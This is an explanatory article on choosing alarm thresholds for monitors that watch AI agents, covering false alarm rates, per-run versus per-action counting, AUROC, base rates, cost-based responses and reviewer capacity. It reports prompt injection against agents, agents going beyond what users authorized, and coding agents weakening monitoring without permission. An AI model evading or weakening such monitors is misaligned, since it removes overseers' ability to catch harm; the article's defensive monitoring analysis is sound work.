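# Setting alarm thresholds for AI agent monitors when no benign baseline exists

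## What an alarm threshold promises and what a benign baseline supplies

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes text or calls a tool (a browser, a command line, a bank's payment interface), reads what the tool returns, and repeats this until the task ends. A run is one task from start to finish. A monitor is a second program that reads the agent's activity and gives it a suspicion score. It may be another language model reading the transcript, a small classifier reading the agent's internal activations, or a statistic over things like step length and screen changes. When the score passes a fixed value, the alarm threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Depending on the set-up, the alarm stops the agent, alerts a human reviewer, or makes the agent try another approach.

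Operators normally choose the threshold by looking at how the monitor scores activity they know is harmless. Many now deploy agents in settings where they have no record of such activity, so they can't use this method.

### Three agents and their monitors

A browser agent carries out instructions such as "book me a nonstop flight" by reading web pages, clicking and typing. Its characteristic danger is prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a page and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for these attacks on text segments from web pages and messages. Each segment is a single comment, email, image caption or piece of interface text.

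A payments agent reads bills and messages and sends transfers. Prompt injection threatens it too, and the timing of an alarm matters a great deal. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built test transcripts partly from simulated banking tasks. They define a monitor by what part of the transcript it sees, at which messages it gives a score, and how it computes that score, which in their tests runs from 1 to 10. The alarm goes off at the first message whose score reaches the threshold. In their injection transcripts, the median distance from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completed harm was two messages. If a payments agent's monitor raises the alarm after the harm is complete, the money has already been sent.

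The build-pipeline agent works in a CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment), an automated sequence that builds, tests, packages and deploys source code. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), explains that attackers like these pipelines because a malicious change travels to every user through the legitimate update channel. Coding agents now work inside them. In June, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of workflows in which agents sort issues, analyze failed builds and update documentation, while a separate threat detection job scans all proposed changes before they take effect. A monitor for the build-pipeline agent would naturally score the proposed change.

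### Setting a threshold from 1,000 harmless runs

Suppose the operator of the payments agent has 1,000 runs that somebody has checked and found harmless, and the monitor has given each run one score between 0 and 100. These runs and their scores are the benign baseline. The calibration set is the part of the baseline that the operator uses to choose the threshold, which here is all 1,000 runs.

The operator decides to tolerate alarms on 1% of harmless runs, which is ten runs in a baseline of 1,000. They sort the baseline scores from highest to lowest and set the threshold at the eleventh, say 71.4, which leaves ten runs above it. The monitor then raises an alarm on any run that scores above 71.4.

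Tied scores complicate setting the threshold a little. If the monitor gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, perhaps 8 of the 1,000 harmless runs score 7 or more and another 24 score exactly 6. Alarming above 6 then flags 0.8% of the harmless runs, alarming above 5 flags 3.2%, and no threshold gives a rate in between. Pramod and colleagues average several scores from the same monitor, which gives a finer scale. It also matters whether a score must reach the threshold or exceed it to raise an alarm, because the two rules can produce very different numbers of alarms when many scores are tied.

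If future harmless runs resemble the 1,000 used to set the threshold, about 1% of them will raise an alarm. The rate is approximate because a different 1,000 runs would have had a different eleventh-highest score, and so a different threshold. The operator can't tell from the threshold how often harmful runs will raise an alarm, because no harmful runs were used to choose it.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this one-sidedness. Its monitor is meant to catch failing tasks by agents that operate a desktop computer, so "harmful" here means "about to fail". Kumar and colleagues set the threshold from successful runs alone, with a 10% limit on false alarms. The realized false alarm rate was 6.6%, and the monitor caught 42.3% of the failures. They needed 71 failed runs to measure that 42.3%, which they could not have calculated from the successful runs. They state that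 their guarantee covers only false alarms.

### False alarm rate, detection rate and precision

Suppose the payments agent then completes 1,020 runs, and an investigation later establishes that 20 of them were harmful.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless runs | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Harmful runs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 995 | 1,020 |

The false alarm rate (often called the false-positive rate, or FPR) is the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate (also called the true-positive rate or recall) is the share of harmful runs that raise an alarm, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Precision depends on the monitor, but it also drops as harm gets rarer.

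In this table, 40% of the alarms are wrong, but the false alarm rate is 1%. People often confuse these two numbers, including in the research literature. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of dataset and agent monitor and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms fell on safe runs. The paper calls this a high "false-positive rate", but it is one minus precision. Calculating the false alarm rate would also require the number of safe runs that raised no alarm. The table has 990 such runs. If it had only 30, the same ten false alarms would give a false alarm rate of 25%, while precision would still be 60%.

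Raising an alarm threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A similar tradeoff appears in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a classifier blocks dangerous actions so that the user need not approve each action by hand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first stage, instructed to err toward blocking, stopped 8.5% of benign tool calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower second stage re-examining whatever the first had flagged, the check stopped only 0.4% of benign calls but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% is rough because it comes from 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees and depends on which of those calls were benign, but Anthropic does not explain how it determined that.

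### Three situations that all get called "no baseline"

Operators say they have "no baseline" in three quite different situations.

The most obvious reason for a missing baseline is that the agent has not run yet. A team that switches on a coding agent in its build pipeline for the first time has no monitor scores from real use, so its first-day threshold comes from staged test runs, a vendor's default setting or a guess.

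In another common case, the agent has been running for weeks but nobody has labelled its logs. The operator can score every logged run with the monitor and set the threshold at the value that 1% of them exceed, but some of those runs may be harmful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are harmful and all 20 score above every harmless run. The threshold then falls in the middle of the harmful runs' scores, so no harmless run in the log raises an alarm, but half of the harmful runs don't raise one either. Contamination is the share of harmful units in a sample that the operator treats as benign.

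A few labels can mislead in the opposite direction. Yan and colleagues consider an operator who has many unlabelled alarms and a small set of runs that raised no alarm and were verified as safe. They warn that the verified runs represent false alarms poorly, because the monitor has already filtered out every run that raised an alarm. They use the verified runs to decide which alarms a reviewer should look at first, and don't change the monitor's decisions. An operator who used those runs to set a new threshold would get more false alarms than intended. Suppose the old threshold alarms on 5% of harmless runs, and the operator picks a new one that 1% of the remaining harmless runs exceed. The new threshold alarms on that 1% of the remaining 95%, and also on the 5% that were left out of the sample because they exceeded the old threshold. In total, it alarms on 5.95% of harmless runs, nearly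 six times the 1% target.

Finally, an operator may have properly labelled harmless activity from another domain or another agent. Threshold transfer means using a threshold chosen in one domain in a different one. Liu and colleagues ran one detector, DataSentinel, with the same settings on several kinds of harmless text. It flagged none of the image captions, 0.5% of the interface text, 2.0% of the comments and issue reports, and 3.5% of the emails and messages. Someone who had tested it only on captions would have expected no false alarms on the other kinds of text. Even the 3.5% rate may not carry over to a live browser agent, because the emails and text messages came from public spam-filtering datasets, and Liu and colleagues caution that these may differ from what a web agent reads.

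Much smaller differences can be enough to push false alarms above the target rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) studied monitors that read an agent's internal activations and monitors that read only the visible text. Gao set thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against tool-using agents, but the main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Calibration and testing used the same agent and attack but different user tasks. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have had less than a 0.2% chance of a result at least this bad.

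An operator with a month of unlabelled logs needs reviewers to label them. An operator with no logs needs test runs to produce some, and one with somebody else's labelled logs needs evidence that the two deployments are alike.

### The alarm unit

A false alarm rate of one percent is incomplete unless we specify the alarm unit, which is what we count alarms over. The unit could be a tool call, a text segment, a web page, a run, or a whole working session. It raises an alarm when at least one score inside it passes the threshold, so the unit's score is equivalent to the highest score inside it.

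Published false alarm rates use different units, often with little emphasis on which one. The 0.4% rate for auto mode is per tool call. Kumar and colleagues count per run. Pramod and colleagues do too, and they count a harmless run as a false alarm if anything in it is flagged.

Converting from a small unit to a large one takes a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that one harmless action raises an alarm, and let a harmless run contain *n* actions. The run stays quiet only if all *n* actions stay quiet. Each does so with probability 1 − *p*, and if the actions are independent the probabilities multiply, so the whole run stays quiet with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The false alarm rate per run is the rest:

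1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Actions within a run are rarely independent. Without that assumption one can only give limits. The run raises an alarm whenever its first action does, so the rate per run is at least *p*. And the chance that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, so the rate is at most *np*, or 1 if *np* is larger than 1. Both limits are attainable. If some quirk of the task trips the monitor at every action or at none, the rate per run is exactly *p*. If no run ever contains two false alarms, it is *np*. Gao proves the limits and works out the independent case for *p* = 5%:

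| Actions per run (*n*) | Lowest possible rate per run | Rate if independent | Highest possible rate per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 22.6% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 40.1% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 64.2% | 100.0% |

Twenty actions is an ordinary run. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues monitored took 6,883 actions over 361 tasks, about 19 per task.

Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to web pages. Their combined text detector, which flags a segment if any of five detectors does, has a false alarm rate of 2.48% on harmless comments and issue reports. Those 806 segments came from 120 pages, an average of 6.717 per page. If false alarms are independent across segments, the rate per page is 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717, or about 15.5%. This is an estimate because they did not count flagged pages directly. The true rate can be at most 16.7%, since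 2.48% of 806 segments is 20 false alarms, which can affect no more than 20 of the 120 pages. The more the false alarms cluster on the same pages, the further the true rate falls below that limit.

The five detectors are also a real example of the upper limit. Converted back into counts, their separate false alarms on the comments are 16, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to the combined detector's 20, so no two detectors flagged the same harmless comment. An operator who stacks several monitors on one agent and hopes their false alarms will overlap should probably expect a total closer to the sum.

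The limits are so far apart (5% to 100% at twenty actions) that it makes sense to skip the conversion and calibrate on whole runs from the start. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for checking agents while they work, records the highest score across the steps of each calibration run and sets the threshold on those maxima, which already reflect any dependence between steps. For the payments agent, the 1,000 scores therefore have to be the highest scores from 1,000 runs. If they were the scores of 1,000 single actions from 50 runs of twenty actions each, the 1% threshold would produce false alarms on about 18% of runs, assuming independence, and would be based on only 50 separate runs.

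A larger unit can reduce detection, because it has more chances to trigger a false alarm and so needs a higher threshold to keep the same false alarm rate. Gao's AgentDojo test treats ten attempts at the same task as one unit, to mimic a system that retries. With a threshold certified for at most 5% false alarms, the monitor that reads only visible text caught 2 of 38 harmful units. When recalibrated for single attempts, it caught 5 of 14. The counts are small, but both results come from the same monitor on the same recorded behavior.

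The right unit is usually whatever takes a reviewer's time or interrupts the work, and for a coding agent that may well be the session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about business customers, reports an analysis by a team at Gusto, a small-business software company. Roughly 10% of Gusto's Claude Code session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial by the automatic check. This is compatible with a block rate of 0.4% per call, since the formula gives a session of about 26 independent calls a 10% chance of at least one block. The two figures come from different companies and different months, so the match proves little beyond the order of magnitude.

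A denial can also be justified. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the check was right to stop him because the agent had drifted from his request. The 10% is therefore the share of sessions with any alarm, justified or not. The share with a false alarm can't be higher than that, but the figure doesn't show what it is. Vorwerck presents the 10% as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. It can't support either claim until someone reviews the denials and labels each one as justified or false.

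Not every denial reaches a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), after a block the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Blocks and returns to manual approval are therefore two kinds of alarm with different rates, and an operator who budgets for one but measures the other will badly misjudge the alarm rate.

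### Why a good ranking score does not set the threshold

Papers on monitors tend to lead with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful unit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1.0 and random scoring gets 0.5. AUROC is a reasonable summary of how well a monitor ranks units, but an operator cannot derive a threshold from it.

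The benign baseline shows where the harmless scores lie on the scale, which AUROC does not. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, because each harmful unit that outranked a harmless one still does, but it makes the correct threshold ten times higher.

AUROC averages over all harmless units, but a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate depends on the highest-scoring 1%. If 20 of 1,000 harmless runs score above every harmful run and the other 980 score below every harmful run, the AUROC is a high 0.98. But a threshold that only 1% of harmless runs exceed lies among the top 20 scores, above all the harmful runs, so the monitor detects none of them.

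On AgentDojo, Gao's monitor based on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold chosen for 5% false alarms. Part of the gap between AUROC and detection comes from the different units, since the AUROC is over single attempts and each case is a set of ten. The test was also two cases short of the 40 harmful cases Gao had set in advance as the minimum for a proper test. But the gap also appears when the units match. On a collection of high-stakes requests, Gao's best monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64% of them at its threshold for 5% false alarms.

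The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, rewarding it only for performance at false alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell. This result was exploratory, and the same method aimed at 5% made detection much worse. Kumar and colleagues found a milder mismatch. On finished runs, counting the agent's output tokens ranked failures almost as well as their full set of signals (AUROC 0.80 against 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant). As live alarms under the same 20% limit on false alarms, the token count detected 38% of failures and the full monitor 56%.

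A monitor can have a good AUROC and still have no usable threshold. In Gao's test on a web agent working in customer-management software, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87. But the calibration set held only 23 independent harmless units, too few to support even a 10% limit on false alarms at the confidence Gao required. The monitor's threshold was therefore set to infinity, and it never raised an alarm during the test.

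## Base rates and costs: when an alarm is worth acting on

In the payments example, 60% of the alarms were correct, largely because harm was common: 20 of the 1,020 runs were harmful. If only 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor with the same threshold would still alarm on 1% of harmless runs and 75% of harmful ones, but fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The operator could not have predicted this from even a very large benign baseline, because a baseline contains no information about how often harm occurs. To decide whether an alarm is worth acting on, the operator also needs some idea of the base rate and of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

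### Axelsson's argument

Designers of intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for signs of attack, ran into this problem in the 1990s. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits what these systems can achieve. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

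The argument has four premises. A small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users writes about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day, almost all of them benign. There are perhaps two attempted attacks a day. Each attempt leaves traces in about ten records, an estimate from an earlier study of attacks on the SunOS operating system. One security officer, who probably has other duties, can respond to only a few alarms.

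These numbers put 20 of the 1,000,000 records in an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the precision:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all units that are harmful and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and raise an alarm. An operator should check what a published "false alarm rate" measures before using it as *f*. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that some papers use the term for one minus precision and others for the share of attacks missed.

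Axelsson first supposes a perfect detection rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The precision is then 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001), or about two thirds. (The 1999 text mistakenly prints 66% as "0.66%".) With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it falls to about 2% even if the system catches every attack. Counting alarms gives the same result. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones.

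A 30-point drop in the detection rate lowered precision by only 8 points, but a false alarm rate 100 times higher made nearly every alarm wrong. The false alarm rate has a larger effect because it is multiplied by a number close to one, while the detection rate is multiplied by the tiny base rate.

The officer also learns very little from the absence of an alarm. In this installation, 99.998% of records are harmless, so even if a monitor never raised an alarm, 99.998% of the records it let through would be harmless. Its accuracy, the share of all records it classifies correctly, would also be 99.998%. Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure because it gives a harmless packet correctly ignored the same weight as an attack correctly caught.

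The next table applies the formula to a monitor that detects 80% of harmful runs.

| Base rate | False alarm rate | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 7.4% | 12.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 44.5% | 1.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.79% | 125 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 7.4% | 12.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.79% | 125 |

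When harm is this rare, a tenfold drop in its base rate has almost the same effect on precision as a tenfold rise in the false alarm rate. So an operator who doesn't know the base rate to within a factor of ten doesn't know the precision to within a factor of ten either, no matter how accurately they have measured the false alarm rate.

Few detectors of the time met the 1-in-100,000 standard. In the journal version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared the standard with published test results. Several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close. He also stressed that his base rate was a subjective assumption and that nobody had proved the standard unreachable.

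### How well the premises hold for AI agents

Harm is sometimes more common than Axelsson assumed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Zhang's own organization, the AI research group Transluce. Monitor evasion meant that the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, and a case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences. The model flagged severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions. At that base rate, a monitor with 80% detection and 1% false alarms has a precision of about 61%, which most reviewers would be happy with.

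In Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the rate was 0.0%. Two cases would have rounded to 0.1%, so the judge found at most one. The same judging method found the behavior dozens of times more often in the public collection, so an operator who used the public figure to estimate their own rate could be badly wrong. The base rate also depends on the definition of harm. If the operator of a build-pipeline agent counts only deliberately planted backdoors, the lower rows of the table are probably the relevant ones.

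The number of events that could trigger a false alarm depends on what the monitor counts as one event. Erbacher reworked the base-rate argument for network packets, using an organization that received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of those packets raise false alarms, that is roughly 443,000 an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, each shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts. This is a good argument against reviewing packets one at a time but a much weaker one against intrusion detection in general, and Erbacher notes that volume is less of a problem when traffic is analyzed by session.

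Alarms on related events also tend to cluster. Erbacher cites a survey of security executives at large companies in which 64% of alerts were redundant. Bayes' rule holds whether or not alarms are independent, so the precision per unit is still correct. But if one odd task sets off twenty alarms, a reviewer can handle them as one case. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, each run has 20 actions, and 2 of the actions in a harmful run are harmful. The base rate is then 1 in 100,000 per action and 1 in 10,000 per run. Suppose also that the false alarm rate is 0.1% per action and that detection is 80% both per action and per run. Then 0.79% of alarms on actions are correct. If the false alarms all fall on the same few runs, the false alarm rate per run is also 0.1%, and precision per run is 7.4%. If they fall independently, the false alarm rate per run is almost 2%, and precision per run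 is 0.4%. Grouping alarms by run can therefore greatly raise precision or lower it, and the operator needs whole benign runs to find out which.

A second check can be applied to the runs that the first one flags. The arithmetic is easier with odds, the probability that a run is harmful divided by the probability that it is not. An alarm multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, which is how many times more often harmful runs raise the alarm than harmless ones do. For 80% detection and 1% false alarms, the ratio is 80. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the first alarm raises the odds from 1 in 9,999 to about 1 in 125. If the second check has the same detection and false alarm rates and makes independent mistakes, its alarm multiplies the odds by 80 again, so 39% of the runs that both checks flag are harmful. However, both checks flag only 64% of harmful runs.

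The two checks are probably not independent if both are language models reading the same transcript, because whatever made a harmless run look suspicious to one may well do the same to the other. If the second model flags half of the harmless runs that the first has flagged, its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and precision after both checks is about 1.3%. An operator should therefore measure the second check's false alarm rate on harmless runs that the first has flagged, since its rate on ordinary runs could be far lower. Using different kinds of evidence may help. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with probes on the model's activations and adds a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

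An operator can also wait for more signals before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines how long a system should wait after a signal about a user before acting. It derives the optimal waiting time, and a simpler "myopic" policy for cases where the optimal policy is too hard to implement. In simulations, the myopic policy did better than several commonly used rules, including "*m*-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of signals.

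Waiting for more signals works because weak evidence accumulates. If each signal is ten times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones, four independent signals turn a base rate of 1 in 10,000 into even odds. But waiting only works if the harm develops slowly enough for four signals to arrive. Judging by the injection transcripts of Pramod and colleagues, a payments agent would often have sent the money by then. Waiting suits a build-pipeline agent better, if nothing is deployed in the meantime.

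### The cost rule

Even an alarm that is usually wrong can be worth acting on if the response is cheap and a miss is expensive. Let *p* be the probability that a run is harmful, given its score. Let *F* be the cost of responding to a harmless run, and *M* the loss that the response would prevent if the run is harmful. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* from false alarms, and not responding has an expected cost of *pM* from misses. The operator should respond when

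*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p*/(1 − *p*) > *F*/*M*

The left side of the second inequality is the odds of harm after seeing the score. By Bayes' rule, these equal the likelihood ratio of the score times the odds before seeing it, *b*/(1 − *b*). Dividing by the prior odds gives the cost rule:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (*F*/*M*)

In words, the operator acts when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds that the activity is benign, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. This is a standard result in decision theory. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) applies the same principle, choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost rather than the lowest probability of error. Minimizing errors can mean switching the monitor off. When 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong 0.01% of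 the time, while the monitor in the table, with 1% false alarms, is wrong about 1% of the time.

To set a threshold with the rule, an operator needs the likelihood ratio at the threshold itself. If higher scores are more suspicious, this ratio is lower than the average over all scores above the threshold. An alarm with an average ratio of 80 may include scores just above the threshold with a ratio of 5, and whether the threshold should move up or down depends on the ratio for those borderline runs. The ratio is also hard to measure directly, because its numerator comes from a collection of harmful runs and its denominator from a benign baseline, and an operator starting out may have neither.

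The right alarm threshold depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. For the payments agent, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a successful harmful run loses $5,000. The operator can make the agent retry the step, hold the payment until someone reviews it, or stop the run. The costs below are invented for illustration. A retry costs almost nothing but often fails to prevent the harm, because the planted instructions may still be there the second time.

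| Response | Cost if the run is harmless | Loss prevented if it is harmful | Likelihood ratio needed to beat doing nothing | Likelihood ratio needed to beat the next milder response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry | $0.50 | $1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Short hold | $5 | $4,000 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Full stop | $50 | $5,000 | 100 | 450 |

For the full stop, the calculation is 9,999 × 50/5,000, or about 100. The last column applies when all three responses are available. Stopping a run costs $45 more than holding it and prevents only $1,000 more in losses, so it makes sense only at ratios above 9,999 × 45/1,000, or about 450. The operator should therefore set three thresholds on the same monitor, so that scores with a ratio between 5 and 15 lead to a retry, those between 15 and 450 to a hold, and anything higher to a full stop.

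The rule is equivalent to a break-even precision of *F*/(*F* + *M*). A full stop is better than doing nothing if at least 1% of such alarms are correct, while a hold needs only about 0.12%. In the precision table, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 0.79% at this base rate. If every alarm led to the same response, a hold would therefore be better than doing nothing and a full stop would be worse, even though more than 99% of the alarms are false.

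Companies already rely on responses that do little harm when an alarm is false. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that works on its own for long periods. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and then tuned it to interrupt less. Starting conservative makes sense when a false alarm delays a user by a few minutes, but it would be much harder to defend if each alarm deleted a day of work.

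If the potential loss is large enough, the rule can justify acting on almost every run. If a missed attack costs $100 million and a full stop still costs $50, the required likelihood ratio is 0.005, so the operator should stop even runs that look much safer than average. The monitor's output then has little effect on the decision. The operator should require human approval for every action that could cause such a loss, or not give the agent the power to take it.

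### When the base rate is unknown

The cost rule needs a base rate, which a team with a new agent usually doesn't have. This is an old problem in security. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a cost measure for intrusion detection that combines operating costs with the damage from missed attacks, and notes that the measure may require an estimate of the base rate of unknown attacks.

Suppose reviewers have checked *n* runs and found no harm. If the true base rate is *b* and the runs are independent, the chance of finding no harm is (1 − *b*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *b* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *b*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *b*, ln(1 − *b*) ≈ −*b*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 clean runs, the base rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to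 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

This only works if the reviewers would have noticed the harm. If they catch 80% of harmful runs, the limit is 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*. If they look only at runs that raised an alarm, finding no incidents is little evidence about the rest. The calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble the reviewed ones, which may stop being true once an attacker discovers the agent.

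A clean sample puts an upper limit on the base rate but is not enough to estimate it. The chance that 1,000 runs are all clean is about 37% if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, 90% if it is 1 in 10,000, and 99% if it is 1 in 100,000. Such a sample makes rates above 0.3% implausible but does little to distinguish between the lower ones. To get a single number, the operator has to assume how plausible each rate was before seeing the sample. Treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand gives an average of about 0.1%, but hardly anyone would defend that assumption for a payments agent.

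Treating the upper limit as the base rate leads operators to overestimate precision. If the operator enters 0.3% as the base rate, a monitor with 80% detection and 1% false alarms appears to have 19% precision. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, its precision is 0.08%. The limit can still rule out a response. At a base rate of 0.3%, a full stop needs a likelihood ratio of at least 3.3 to beat doing nothing, and at any lower base rate it needs more. Scores with a ratio below 3.3 therefore don't justify a full stop, but no particular higher ratio is guaranteed to be enough, because the true base rate could be much lower than the limit.

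Even without a known base rate, reviewing alarms can sometimes show whether they are worth acting on, because the break-even precision depends only on costs. Suppose reviewers examine 300 alarms with scores just above the threshold and find that all are false. By the rule of three, the precision there is below 1% at 95% confidence. In the payments example, that is below break-even, so full stops at that score lose money.

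### Alert counts

The number of alerts a monitor produces is not a reliable substitute for the base rate. OpenAI reported in a 2026 account of monitoring its internal coding agents that tens of millions of runs produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most about one alert per 20,000 runs. Many of those alerts came from people deliberately testing the system.

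The alert rate is *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*, where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. It includes both correct and false alarms but no misses. If all the alerts were tests or mistakes, the monitor would have found no real harm. If they were all real but the monitor caught only a tenth of such cases, the base rate would be ten times the alert rate. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything its employees had independently reported, but employees may notice only the obvious cases.

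The count is more informative about false alarms. All the false alarms at this severity are among the roughly 1,000 alerts, and almost all the runs were presumably harmless, so the false alarm rate can't be much above 1 in 20,000 per run. That limit is a twentieth of the lower rate in the precision table and within a factor of about five of the standard Axelsson set for his much smaller unit. The corresponding detection rate is still unknown.

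To measure a base rate, reviewers have to examine runs whether or not those runs raised an alarm. Zhang did this by judging whole collections of sessions, although the result depends on the judge's mistakes. If a judge flags a share *q* of sessions, the base rate is (*q* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*), where *d* and *f* are the judge's own detection and false alarm rates. With 80% detection and 1% false alarms, the 1.9% flagged in SWE-chat would mean a true rate of 1.1%. The judge's false alarm rate was probably below 1%, since it flagged at most one of the 3,671 Transluce sessions, but it could be higher on the more varied public sessions. OpenAI's October 2026 account lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring. Such an audit can supply a base rate if it includes a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm.

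### Choosing a response across a range of base rates

If the operator can only narrow the base rate to a range, they can look for a response that does reasonably well across that range. The next table shows the net benefit per million runs of each of the three responses for the payments agent, compared with ignoring the alarms. The figures are for an operator who uses the same response for every alarm, with a monitor that has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate.

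| Response to every alarm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Largest shortfall from the best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry | $795,000 | $75,000 | $3,000 | $2,705,000 |
| Short hold | $3,150,000 | $270,000 | −$18,000 | $350,000 |
| Full stop | $3,500,000 | −$100,000 | −$460,000 | $463,000 |

Each response is the best one at some base rate. The last column shows the largest gap, across all base rates, between each response and the best one available. Choosing the response with the smallest such gap is called minimax regret, and here that response is the short hold. It loses a little money if harm is very rare, and gives up 10% of the possible benefit if harm is common.

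The choice depends heavily on the upper limit of the base rate. After 1,000 clean runs, the operator can rule out only rates above 0.3%. If the rate could be that high, the hold's largest shortfall grows to nearly $2 million and the full stop becomes the better choice. The operator needs about 3,000 clean runs to lower the limit to 0.1%, where the hold is the better choice. The hold also produces about 10,000 false alarms per million runs. The calculation assumes each one costs $5, which is realistic only while there are enough reviewers to check every held payment promptly.

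## What review capacity and alert fatigue allow

Somebody has to review each of the short hold's 10,000 false alarms. In *SherAgent* (2026), a study of automated attack investigation, human analysts took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, the false alarms take 2,500 hours, which is more than a full-time employee works in a year. An operator who can't pay for those hours needs a higher threshold, even if the cost rule gives a lower one.

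Reviewers may also get worse at judging alarms as alarms accumulate. This is called alert fatigue, a term that covers several different problems. Reviewers may lack the time, so they skim alarms or leave them unread. They may have the time but have learned to distrust the monitor, so they close each alarm after a glance. Or they may read carefully and still miss a harmful run because they so rarely see one.

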